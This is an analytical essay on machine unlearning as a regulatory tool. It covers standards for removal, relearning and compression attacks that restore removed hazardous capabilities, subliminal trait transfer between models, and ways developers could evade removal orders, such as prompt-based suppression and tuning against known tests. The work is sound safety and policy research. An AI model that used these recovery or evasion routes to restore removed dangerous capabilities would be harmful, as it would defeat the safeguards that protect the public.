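The "max" is the highest score from any attempt in any format, so one successful attempt is enough to fail the model. The damage limit prevents a developer from passing with a model that can no longer do anything. Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, tested existing methods on fairly small public models, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills, and found none that met their requirements.

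Whether an ability counts as removed depends on the attacker's budget, B. Proud and Fram accept that an attacker with enough computing power can always train a new model from scratch, so no one can obey an order that an ability must never come back. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) presents a method that generally slowed recovery at the stronger levels of attack, but with this method, as with every other in the comparison, a strong enough attack still restored the ability. The paper claims only "increased resistance to recovery". A legal version of this standard needs a figure for B, in training examples, computing time or money.

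Xu and colleagues propose a broader rule for passing. It also limits leftover influence, useful performance and side effects, but it requires the model to stay within those limits at several points in time and along every route by which the information could return. For example, a searchable document store or long-term memory may supply information that the weights have lost. Testers must set the limits before judging the result, and if a test is missing, the claim is unsupported.

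### One example under all three standards

In a hypothetical case, a regulator tests a model on four-option questions about a dangerous subject and sets a limit of 30%. The model scores 80% before treatment and 25% after it. A reference model that the developer trained without the forget set scores 45%. Testers then give both models the same small amount of extra training on the subject. The treated model climbs back to 76%, and the reference model reaches 50%.

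| | Treated model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the extra training | 25% | 45% |
| Score after the extra training | 76% | 50% |
| Output standard, limit 30% | Passes | Fails |
| Retraining standard | Fails | Passes by definition |
| Recovery standard, limit 30% | Fails | Fails |

The treated model passes the output standard because its score of 25% is what guessing would give. It fails the retraining standard because that score is 20 points below the reference model's, assuming that repeated retraining runs would also score near 45%. It would fail even if the developer adjusted it to score exactly 45%. Let S be the set of models that score above 70% after this extra training. If nearly all treated models belong to S and almost no retrained ones do, the two probabilities of membership are far apart, and the ε–δ conditions fail for any strict choice of ε and δ.

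It also fails the recovery standard, because 76% is far above 30%. The same extra training added 5 points to the reference model's score and 51 to the treated model's. Some of the 51 points may be new learning, but most of the gain probably came from knowledge that the treatment had left in place. Recovery is easy to misread without a reference model for comparison. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found high restoration rates even in retrained models, because they had inherited general features from an earlier stage of training that nobody repeated.

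The reference model fails the output standard even though the forget set had no influence on it. If a model picks at random among the four choices whenever it can't answer a question, a score of 45% means it can answer about 27% of the questions without guessing, compared with about 73% for the original model. The reference model learned those answers from other data. A score of 30% would mean it could answer only about 7%. To get there, the developer would have to widen the forget set or suppress the remaining capability, and neither step concerns the data on the original list.

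Bogen and colleagues give a real case of the same kind. The image generator CommonCanvas can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, even though its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of him. Its developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse, but these included people's own photographs, some of them taken at Disney World.

Data mandates and hazard mandates therefore need different standards. An order like the one against Everalbum takes back an improper gain, and the reference model shows what the company would have had without that gain. In the numerical example, a data mandate should leave the developer with the reference model's 45%. The treated model's 25% does not meet that standard, because the developer can recover most of the improper gain with a little training.

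The reference model's 45% is too high for a hazard mandate, and so is its 50% after extra training. The recovery standard with a fixed limit suits such a mandate much better.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks these outcomes on a single scale with three levels: suppressed behaviour, weakened internal traces, and "true forgetting", which it defines as equivalence to retraining from scratch. This ranking is sensible for deleted data but can mislead when the goal is to remove a hazard, since the reference model in the example has reached the top level and still contains too much hazardous knowledge.

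### What should count as unlearning

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for the retraining standard, exact or approximate. They complain that researchers now use it for almost any method that stops a language model from producing something, including training the model to refuse, scrambling its internal signals, overwriting a fact, or putting a filter in front of the model. These methods can be useful, but they don't guarantee that the model resembles one trained without the data.

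Yoon and colleagues find the same slippage in the field's own tests. The TOFU benchmark compared each treated model with one retrained without the forget set. Several later papers used TOFU without the retrained model and counted it as success when the treated model failed to reproduce the answers. A model that refuses every question scores very well on that measure, although a retrained model would often give a partly correct answer. WMDP never had a forget set like TOFU's, so they class it as a test of suppression.

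A model can pass an unlearning test and still keep capabilities it derived from the data it was supposed to unlearn. Suppose a developer takes worked solutions to mathematics problems from another company's model without permission and trains its own model on them, which makes the model better at mathematics in general. If the developer later has to unlearn the solutions, a tester might check that the model now fails the original problems. A model that simply refused those problems would pass and keep all of its improved reasoning.

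A proper test would use new problems from outside the forget set and compare the treated model's results with the reference model's. If the reference model can't solve them, the treated model shouldn't be able to either. Yoon and colleagues accept that this is uncomfortable, because everybody may want to keep the lost skill. But they don't count a method as unlearning if it deliberately preserves a skill that the forget set produced. If the reference model can solve the problems because of its other training, the treated model should keep that ability.

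A practical objection is that nobody will retrain a leading model just to have something to compare against. Yoon and colleagues reply that a goal does not change because it is expensive to reach, and that developers who use a substitute should say what it does and doesn't approximate. This is a good answer for scientists but an incomplete one for a regulator, because the developer would choose the substitute and has an interest in the result of the comparison.

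Their vocabulary would help most with data mandates. An order that used "unlearn" without defining it would achieve little, because a developer could cite published research that uses the word for a filter. Yoon and colleagues would accept the broad use with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", if each label came with a stated guarantee. An order could state the guarantee and leave the word out.

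### When controlling the output is enough

Controlling a model's outputs is sometimes enough to satisfy the law. If the harm happens when a user sees somebody's address or a copyrighted passage, reliably blocking that output prevents it. Yoon and colleagues agree that this is often sufficient when the goal is only to control what the model discloses. Bogen and colleagues suggest that suppression often seems to be "what interested parties really care about". They cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to keep certain links out of search results in the member states, without necessarily requiring it to delete the underlying data.

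Kota takes a similar position on privacy in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*. Kota is a product manager at Microsoft, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. When someone asks a company to erase their data, Kota says it should delete the stored records and keep them out of all future training, but leave existing models alone. The company can guarantee and audit that exclusion today, whereas unlearning is not yet reliable enough for compliance. One person's influence is also spread very thinly across a model's billions of weights.

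Kota attaches three conditions to the argument. The original training must have been lawful, the request must come from a single person, and tests must show that the model isn't memorising or leaking the data. If any condition fails, retraining becomes an option again. The argument would not have helped Everalbum, which in the FTC's view failed the first condition, and it doesn't fit a hazard mandate, which isn't about one person's records. Kota also concedes that no regulator has tested the position in enforcement.

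Output control cannot fulfill a data mandate meant to take back an improper gain, because the developer keeps the better model. It may work when the aim is to protect privacy or reduce a hazard, but Bogen and colleagues give five reasons not to expect too much from either suppression or removal.

1. Suppressing an output doesn't remove the training data's influence, so it won't satisfy a law that demands removal.
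2. Removing data doesn't reliably suppress outputs, as CommonCanvas shows. A model can even produce a deleted phone number by generalising from other numbers.
3. A model differs from its outputs, which also depend on what the user types. A user can put the missing information into the prompt, and the model can then reason with it as if nothing had happened.
4. An output differs from its use. A harmless detail about one chemical reaction may be the last piece that a poisoner needs.
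5. Both methods have side effects on knowledge that nobody meant to touch.

The third and fourth points limit what any standard for the model can achieve. A model could satisfy the recovery standard and still help a user who supplies the dangerous document, because it can still read and explain text. Removing that ability too would leave a model hardly worth selling. Bogen and colleagues think it would go too far to remove all of high school chemistry because someone could derive toxic formulas from it. They therefore advise policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X".

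Removing weapons knowledge from a model makes it safer if most would-be attackers don't already have a document containing that knowledge. A regulator can reasonably want that reduction in risk, but the removal order then has to specify how large a reduction it requires.

### One model behind two products

Anthropic's current top models show how output control differs from removal in practice. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two products as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it, while Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for access. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an independent commentary on the company's safety documentation, also identifies the safeguards as the only difference between them.

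Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published when the two models launched in June, describes a safeguard of this kind. When a user asks Fable about certain topics, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The user gets a weaker answer, but Fable still has the capability to give a better one.

Fable's safeguards make little difference to its score on a test of scientific research tasks, where they rarely intervene. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, lists scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards step in. The page gives cybersecurity and protein design scores only for Mythos, so it doesn't show how much the safeguards reduce Fable's performance in the areas they are meant to protect.

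A developer can also change a safeguard far more easily than it can restore an ability it has removed. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests, but it kept blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic had said at launch that the first settings were deliberately cautious and that it would reduce false alarms, so the change was open and expected. If it had removed the biology knowledge from the weights, it would have had to train the model again to restore it.

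Anthropic openly calls these measures safeguards and doesn't claim to have removed any capability, so this isn't creative compliance. It would be if a developer presented the same measures as removal.

Testers applying an output standard to the public products could find that Fable passes and Mythos fails, although their weights are identical. A recovery standard applies to the weights, so both would get the same result. If Anthropic had to meet that standard for cyberattack skills, it would have to remove them for everyone, including the vetted security teams that use Mythos for defence.

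## What is left in models that pass removal tests

A model can refuse every question about capital cities and still know most of the capitals. Proud and Fram showed this in November 2026, using facts about geography and films as harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, and programming in Perl as a stand-in for a dangerous skill.

For the geography test, two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, were trained to refuse questions about places. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, such as "What is the capital of Canada?", so they would have passed any test that only counted correct answers. When given a list of possible answers that included the true one, the copies picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model.

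A much weaker model had proposed the options, and Proud and Fram point out that it would have done just as well alone. Over all 159 facts, including those where the options did not contain the true answer, the treated copies were right 83.7% of the time, while the weaker model's most common suggestion was right 85.2% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that the knowledge survived, since the copies needed something to tell Ottawa from Toronto, but poor evidence that it would help anybody. Capitals are easy for a weaker model to propose, but it would probably never have proposed the true answer for a rare and dangerous fact.

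The programming results are more worrying because the skill itself came back. Proud and Fram wanted Qwen3-8B to lose at least half of its Perl performance, while its success rates in two related languages, Python and Bash, fell by less than ten percentage points each. They measured performance by running the programs the model wrote. Qwen3-8B passes its input through 36 layers, each with its own weights. When Proud and Fram edited all 36, Perl performance collapsed too suddenly for anyone to stop training reliably at the right moment. In one run, the share of Perl problems solved dropped from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps.

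Editing a single layer worked more gradually, and each of the five runs produced a saved copy that met every limit. All five copies then regained at least half of their lost performance after training on eight examples.

Eight examples can hardly teach a programming language, so much of the skill must have stayed in the weights. The experiment also favored the method, because Proud and Fram picked the stopping points afterwards. When they had to decide during training, with edits to all the layers, three of five runs damaged Bash before removing enough Perl. The largest model in the study had eight billion weights and none of the subjects was dangerous, so the numbers may not apply to weapons knowledge in a leading model.

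### Two ways to edit a finished model

Most removal methods either make the forbidden answers less likely or scramble the model's internal signals. To make answers less likely, gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse:

new weight = old weight + η × (slope of the error on the forget set)

Used alone, this soon wrecks the whole model. Developers therefore add a retain set, which is a collection of examples of what the model should still do well. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, write the combined target as

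L = −L_forget + L_retain

L_forget is the error on the forget set and L_retain is the error on the retain set. Training minimizes L, which raises L_forget, because that term has a minus sign, and lowers L_retain. Newer versions also keep the model close to a frozen copy of the original, which prevents collapse but can leave the model almost unchanged.

The scrambling approach alters the numbers that each layer passes to the next, which researchers call internal representations. Its best-known form is RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. The developer feeds the model text about the hazardous subject and trains chosen layers to produce numbers that point in a fixed random direction. On ordinary text, the developer penalises any change from the numbers the original model produced. Later layers then receive nonsense when the subject is hazardous and normal numbers otherwise.

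RMU was introduced in 2024 together with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and researchers now mostly use RMU as a baseline for newer methods. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model can score well above the 25% expected from guessing without knowing any biology.

Proud and Fram tried 24 settings of RMU on geography. The deepest edits cut the model's accuracy to between 47% and 60% on one type of question, but the model still gave every true answer when asked another way. All 24 settings also damaged other abilities more than the researchers allowed.

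### How quickly the score climbs back

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) split the forget set to separate recovered knowledge from new learning. They applied the removal method to the whole set, retrained the model on four fifths of it, and tested the model on the remaining fifth, which they had chosen to overlap as little as possible with the rest. So the retraining could not have taught the model those answers directly.

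RMU had lowered the model's score on cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%, close to guessing. The retraining raised it back up to 54.6%. RMU had also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 65.1% to 52.8%, so the developer would have accepted a large loss of general knowledge for a removal that did not last.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the weakness to where these methods change the model. A few dominant directions, shared by many examples, account for most of the variation in a model's internal representations. Removal methods mostly change the representations along those directions, and further training often reverses more than 90% of the change. The researchers' own method shifts the changes to minor directions instead. Combined with two other techniques, it lowered the score to 25.9%, and the same retraining raised the score only to 31.6%.

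Other research has also found that the usual methods fail quickly. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) reports that 32 steps of further training closed more than half of the gap that a popular likelihood-lowering method had opened.

LOCUS, which *Where, What, and How to Forget* introduced in November 2026, is one of the more careful attempts to slow this down. It looks for the parts of the network that contribute most to the hazardous answers and edits only those parts, avoiding changes along directions that matter for ordinary tasks. On Qwen3-8B, it preserved 95.8% of general performance, compared with 87.4% for gradient ascent.

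| Study and method | Subject | Original score | After removal | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, RMU | Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| Xiao and colleagues, best combination | Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| *Where, What, and How to Forget*, gradient ascent | Biology | 64.8% | 38.9% | 64.5% |
| *Where, What, and How to Forget*, LOCUS | Biology | 64.8% | 37.8% | 58.4% |

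The two studies used different models and different amounts of retraining, so their figures can be compared only within each study. After 25 retraining steps, the LOCUS model had regained about a quarter of its lost score, while the gradient ascent model had regained 85%. After 100 steps, the LOCUS model had regained about three quarters.

The LOCUS study also suggests that looking inside a model may not settle whether hazardous knowledge is gone. The study trained simple classifiers to read that knowledge out of the model's internal representations. They still succeeded about 68% of the time after gradient ascent, but only about 31.5% of the time in the layers that LOCUS had edited, which is not far above chance. An inspector might reasonably have concluded from the LOCUS result that the knowledge was gone, yet most of the score came back.

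It is also unclear how much a developer gains by locating an ability before removing it. Removing the locating step hurt LOCUS more than removing any other step. But Proud and Fram tried four other ways of locating facts or concepts, and none clearly beat edits made without locating anything. Models edited using one of these methods resisted recovery, but so did several models whose edited features were chosen at random.

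### Compression can undo a removal

Developers often compress a model before releasing it, to save memory and money. One common method stores each weight in four bits by rounding it to the nearest of 16 values, which are scaled to fit the surrounding weights.

This matters because removal methods spread tiny changes over billions of weights. Suppose the nearest values compression permits for one weight are 0.0100 and 0.0108. The original weight is 0.010200, and the removal method moves it to 0.010202. Compression rounds both to 0.0100, and the edit disappears. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) calculate in *Forgetting That Sticks* that in a real model with eight billion weights, the typical change is around 0.000001, while the smallest gap between permitted values is about 0.00084.

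An earlier study, from 2025, reported that compression could bring back up to 83% of what a method had removed. Sadhu and colleagues use a different scale, and their figures look milder. They report a recovery of up to 5 percentage points in one place and 6 to 7 in another. They also found methods whose effects survived compression, but in most of their experiments these methods had hardly removed anything, lowering the hazardous score by 1.6 points on average.

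MANSU, a removal method, changes only about 3% of a model's weights and enlarges any change that rounding would otherwise erase during compression. In its developers' tests, the model's hazardous-knowledge score fell by a further 4 points after compression, and its general-knowledge score stayed within 3 points of the original. The edits survived rounding in these tests, but further training could still undo them.

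Milder rounding can have a similar effect. Developers usually train in 32-bit numbers and release the model in 16-bit ones. In two of Proud and Fram's Perl runs, the removal looked between 2.3 and 7.2 times weaker in the saved 16-bit copies than it had during training. Rounding also erased most of the gain from their gentlest attempts to restore Perl, though stronger attempts kept nearly all of their gains. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested, and a developer could report an accurate score for a version that customers never receive.

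### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

Data filtering removes hazardous documents before training, so the developer doesn't have to edit a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Their filter first checked every document against a list of terms that appear in dual-use biology. The strictest version removed any document with at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the main training documents. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a trained classifier, which could let them back in. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

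The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on subjects other than biology, and far worse on the hazardous biology questions. They also withstood much more retraining than edited models do. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the models still showed substantial resistance to relearning the hazardous material. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

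The contrast was even clearer when the researchers continued training on harmless text. Training on Wikipedia articles did not improve the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking, a scrambling method that works similarly to RMU. A customer who adapted a circuit-broken model for a harmless purpose could therefore restore the hazard by accident.

Filtering left several things in place:

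- The models could still use hazardous information that somebody gave them. When a question came with a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models did well.
- Circuit breaking did block that use, and the two defences together worked better than either alone, but no model withstood a combination of further training and supplied text.
- Filtering seems to do little against bad behaviour, as opposed to knowledge. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke.

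O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model learns precise facts from a small number of documents but can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests from almost anywhere. If they are right, filtering would work much better for an order about weapons knowledge than for one about how a model behaves.

The researchers also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not "a very large amount". Anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run many more. They think good training data may be the real obstacle, since building WMDP and its datasets cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect.

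A bigger doubt is that a capable model may still assemble dangerous answers from harmless knowledge. For this reason, *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) considers unlearning better suited to removing identifiable data than to controlling capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment tested this only weakly, because they stopped training when the unfiltered model reached 50% on the biology test, and a model at that level is unlikely to work out much for itself. Today's leading models reason far better, so results from 2025 may overstate how well filtering would work for them.

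Another drawback of filtering for regulators is that it has to happen before training. If an evaluation finds a dangerous ability in a finished model, the developer can only filter the data and train again, which is the expense that removal methods exist to avoid. Proud and Fram blame the failure of their own edits partly on ordinary training, which scatters related concepts across shared weights. They suggest, but haven't yet tried, steering whatever the model learns about a hazardous subject into a separate group of weights during the original training. The developer could then delete that group if the ability later proved dangerous.

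### What passes to a successor model

Developers often use distillation, which trains a new model (the student) to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher), mainly to make smaller models that cost less to run. If a removal order covers the teacher, the regulator also needs to know whether the student inherits the capability the order was meant to remove. Two lines of research seem to reach opposite conclusions on this.

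Lee and colleagues found that distillation can leave an unwanted skill in a model. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and an otherwise identical one on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When both were then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started with random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The researchers found the same pattern with arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the unwanted skills.

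This result counts against any version of the retraining standard that compares only outputs. The formerly bilingual model's outputs almost perfectly matched those of a model that had never been trained on Korean, yet its weights still contained Korean.

Lee and colleagues then replaced the English-only teacher with one a developer could actually have, a bilingual model whose Korean they had suppressed with an ordinary removal method. Students with random starting weights again relearned Korean slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The quality of the suppression mattered. In the arithmetic test, a teacher that RMU had damaged produced a less robust student.

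Training a student from random weights costs a great deal, so they also tried a compromise called UNDO, which only partly erases the suppressed model before repairing it:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) × θ_suppressed + α × β × N

Here θ_suppressed is the list of weights after suppression, N is a list of random numbers, and β sets the scale of that noise. α runs from 0, which leaves the suppressed model unchanged, to 1, which replaces it with noise. The damaged model then learns from the suppressed one until it works again. A higher α makes the skill harder to recover, but the repair takes more computation. At its strongest, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% as much computation, and the researchers had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

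Those figures come from models with 100 million weights. On WMDP, with a public model of two billion weights, UNDO made recovery harder but lowered general knowledge scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little distillation, since they used a tiny fraction of the original model's training text. That may well be true, but this experiment can't confirm it.

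Research on subliminal learning points to the opposite answer. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from data with no apparent connection to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. For example, they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that students can also pick up related traits.

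Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models that started from different random weights, and their theory suggested why. If teacher and student share a starting point, copying any of the teacher's outputs tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since shown that a shared starting point isn't necessary, although it helps a lot. They gave small models a preference for an animal and measured how much more likely their students became to name it. They counted a student as affected only if its increase was larger than that of every student in a control group.

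When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of the students met that test, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and read their training data in a different order, 19% met it, with a median rise of 0.8 points. A few rose much further, one by 61.1 points.

Checking the numbers for hidden messages would probably not have helped. Tang and colleagues made new sequences that preserved only how often the teacher used each number, and these still carried 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another.

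*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* challenges the finding on different grounds. Its title attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Tang and colleagues saw preferences pass between models without LoRA, so the title is probably too strong.

The two lines of research are easier to reconcile once their conditions are side by side.

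| | Lee and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| State of the teacher | It did not show the unwanted skill | It showed the trait, which the researchers had added |
| What might pass on | A skill (Korean, or multiplication and division) | A preference for an animal |
| Student with the teacher's or original model's weights | Relearned the skill quickly | Usually acquired the preference |
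| Student with other weights | Random weights: relearned slowly | Weights of a different trained model: usually little or no effect |

In both cases, the risky student is the one that starts from the old weights. A developer who suppresses an ability, trains a successor from random weights on the suppressed model's outputs, and never uses the old weights again has some evidence that the successor lacks the ability. Neither study provides such evidence for a successor made by fine-tuning the old model.

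Neither study shows what happens if the teacher still has the forbidden skill and the developer only keeps hazardous subjects out of the teacher's outputs. Animal preferences are too unlike weapons skills for results about them to answer that question. But developers use distillation because it passes on abilities, so a student would probably gain at least the general reasoning shown in the teacher's harmless answers. That reasoning may itself be a derived capability that the order was meant to cover.

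### Open weights and models that stay on the developer's servers

The relearning results and the findings about stripping out refusals matter most for models with open weights, because anyone who has the weights can train them further, and nobody can recall the copies. Users of a model on the developer's servers normally can't change it. But some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and Cloud and colleagues ran some of their subliminal learning experiments on OpenAI's models through such a service. The relearning results also apply to models offered this way, but the developer can inspect the customer's training data and refuse the job.

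Several other findings apply no matter who holds the weights. Users of a hosted model can ask the same thing in a different form or paste in a document. Damage to neighbouring skills affects every customer. A developer may compress its own model before deploying it, and what successor models inherit does not depend on who hosts them.

Filtering may suit served models better than open-weight ones in one respect. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a model without dual-use knowledge and give only trusted users access to a library that contains it. The model's ability to use supplied text is a weakness when the weights are public, but here it would let vetted researchers use the knowledge while everyone else got the model without it. Anthropic could in principle offer something like this in place of its two versions of one model, although a library supplies facts more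 easily than it supplies a practised skill such as finding software flaws.

The developer also has the weights of every model it serves. If eight examples can restore half of a skill, a developer that removed a skill to satisfy a regulator can bring much of it back with very little effort.

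## Where a removal duty leaves room for avoidance

A plainly worded order can leave a reluctant developer free to keep the ability, so it may have nothing to restore. Suppose a regulator writes, "The developer shall unlearn the listed data and certify the result." A willing developer would know roughly what to do, but a reluctant one would ask its lawyers which data and models the order covers, what counts as unlearning, which test decides whether it has complied, who may keep using the original model, what the deadline is, and which company in which country has to do the work.

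No regulator has issued a capability removal order, so there are no examples of anyone avoiding one. But AI companies and researchers have done some of the things that could be used to avoid such an order, either under other duties or under none. Evidence for the remaining weak points comes from fields such as accounting and environmental law.

### The data and the models

The word "listed" limits the duty to the data on the list, which the developer will probably draft, since nobody else knows in detail what data it used for training. Suppose the order concerns 10,000 chemistry papers that a company copied without permission, and the company lists those files. Its training data also contains translations and summaries of the papers, and forum posts that quote them. Even if the company removes the influence of the listed files perfectly, the model will still retain much of the papers' content.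 The company keeps most of its advantage in chemistry and can truthfully certify that it unlearned the listed data.

An honest company could submit the same list, because often nobody can identify every record behind a fact. An inspector would learn more from how the company searched, and what it did if it came across a translation, than from the list.

The Everalbum order has a limit of this kind in its definitions, because it covers only models developed with users' "Biometric Information", meaning data that depicts or describes a person's physical traits. Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021), in *FTC Breaks New Ground on Retention of Intellectual Property and Data*, asked whether Everalbum also had to delete models derived from improperly obtained data that was not biometric. The order's wording did not require this, so a model trained only on the dates and places of users' photos would have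 fallen outside it. The FTC also required Everalbum to delete photos only from users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. The company could keep everyone else's, although it generally needed their consent before training face recognition on them.

The simple duty doesn't mention a model. Any reader would add "from the model", and a developer could take that to mean only the model it currently sells. Developers also save copies at intervals during training, called checkpoints, and keep older versions and smaller models distilled from the main one. Many also keep synthetic data, which is text generated by one model for training another. Synthetic data isn't "listed data", even if the model that generated it was trained only on listed data.

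The developer gains most from keeping a checkpoint from before the removal, because it has the full capability and can be the starting point for the next product. A successor built from those weights would probably inherit much of the capability the order was meant to remove. But developers have good reasons to save checkpoints, such as resuming a crashed run, and an evaluator needs the original model to measure what the removal achieved.

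There seems to be no public case of a developer using this narrow reading to keep a checkpoint, so this avoidance route is an inference. The nearest precedent is the orphan subsidiary. The Everalbum order closes this gap much better than the simple duty does, because it covers models developed "in whole or in part" with the data, which plainly includes checkpoints.

### The method

The word "unlearn" gives the developer even more room for avoidance. *CAP* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents an unlearning method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small model with 0.6 billion weights reads the user's question and writes a short instruction. The system places this instruction in front of the question and gives both to the large model, which answers.

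The small model learns by trial and error to write two kinds of instruction. A forgetting instruction earns a reward when the large model's answer departs from the correct one, and a retaining instruction earns a reward when the answer matches it. The full reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × R_info + λ₂ × R_label + λ₃ × R_length

R_info is high when answers under a forgetting instruction reveal little about the correct answer and answers under a retaining instruction stay close to it. R_label depends on whether the answer was right or wrong, and R_length is higher for instructions near a target length. The three λs set how much each part counts.

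The scores fall a long way. In the table, the scores for the three hazardous subjects are from WMDP.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.8% → 35.9% | 74.0% → 37.8% | 66.5% → 29.1% | 84.7% → 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.6% → 30.3% | 69.9% → 34.5% | 67.5% → 32.6% | 84.5% → 82.4% |
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 24.8% | 44.3% → 24.5% | 45.8% → 26.6% | 54.1% → 51.5% |

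Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored lower on hazardous questions with CAP than with two methods that edit the model's weights. A regulator who looked only at these scores would prefer CAP, even though it removes nothing from the model.

CAP leaves all of the training influence in the model. The paper lists "full recoverability by simply removing the prompt generator" as an advantage, and concludes that CAP is "reversible" and "immediately deployable for regulatory compliance". A developer that used CAP to answer a removal order would save the cost of retraining, keep the original model intact, and could switch the instructions off for any customer.

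The meaning of "unlearn" also changes within a few pages of the paper. Wang and colleagues start from the retraining standard, then define the goal in terms of the model's outputs because many companies keep their weights private. Finally, they treat a lower score on the hazardous questions as stronger unlearning.

The paper does offer some evidence of a deeper effect. The internal signals of another model, LLaMA2-7B, respond less strongly to hazardous words when the instruction is present, which the paper calls "deep unlearning". But the instruction is part of the model's input, and different input produces different signals, so the old signals return when the instruction is removed.

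Wang and colleagues say openly that the weights stay the same, so none of this is dishonest. A hospital that rents a model from another company can't edit it, and a method like CAP may be the best it can do. The paper is evidence that researchers offer suppression as unlearning for compliance purposes, but there is no sign so far that any developer has offered it to a regulator as removal.

### The test and the certificate

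A duty to "certify the result" leaves the developer to choose the test, the pass mark and the person who signs. Any capability the test doesn't measure can remain in the model. A developer that knows the questions in advance can also keep adjusting its removal method until the score looks right.

CAP gives an idea of how much the choice of settings can matter. Wang and colleagues tried different settings and scored each on WMDP's biology questions. The score was 35.1% when the small model wrote one pair of instructions per question, 24.8% with three pairs, and 29.4% with six. The default is three, and the defaults for the other two settings they varied also had the lowest hazardous scores on the same test. Comparing settings this way is common practice in machine learning, and they published the less flattering scores too. But once someone has used a test to compare settings, a good score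 on it is weaker evidence about questions the test doesn't contain.

Developers also have an innocent reason to prefer public tests, since outsiders can repeat them. Deliberately cheating on an official test, as Volkswagen did, would be evasion.

The Everalbum case shows how little the public may learn from a certificate. The World Privacy Forum, a non-profit group, asked the FTC to publish the company's compliance report, and the agency agreed, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, had sworn to the report in May 2022. Its ten pages plus exhibits cover the deletion duty in one sentence, which states that the company "timely submitted written statements to the Commission confirming it deleted the data required". The report omits how many models the company deleted and how its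 staff decided which ones the order covered. The earlier statements may have contained more, but the order only required them to confirm the deletion and describe anything the company had kept for legal reasons.

Elsewhere in the report, Paravision swears that the technology it sells "was not trained on" data from the Ever app. That is narrower than the order's phrase, "developed in whole or in part using". A model can be developed using photos without being trained on them, for example if an older model that had learned from the photos helped to label the new training images. Nothing suggests that Paravision did this, and lawyers may simply have thought "trained on" was clearer, but the published report does not rule it out.

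### Exemptions

The simple duty has no exemptions, but any developer would ask for some, often with good reason. The developer's engineers need the original model to check what the removal did, academics want to study that model, and security teams want to use its attack skills for defence.

If a removal mandate exempts some copies of a model, those copies keep the full capability and the developer continues to profit from it. A model kept "for internal use" can write code and training data for public models. A research partner can do commercial work and call it research, as critics accused Japan of doing with whaling. A list of trusted customers can grow until it includes nearly everyone willing to pay. These abuses are all inferences from how exemptions work elsewhere, and in the first year it would be hard to tell a developer that abuses its exemptions from one that uses them properly.

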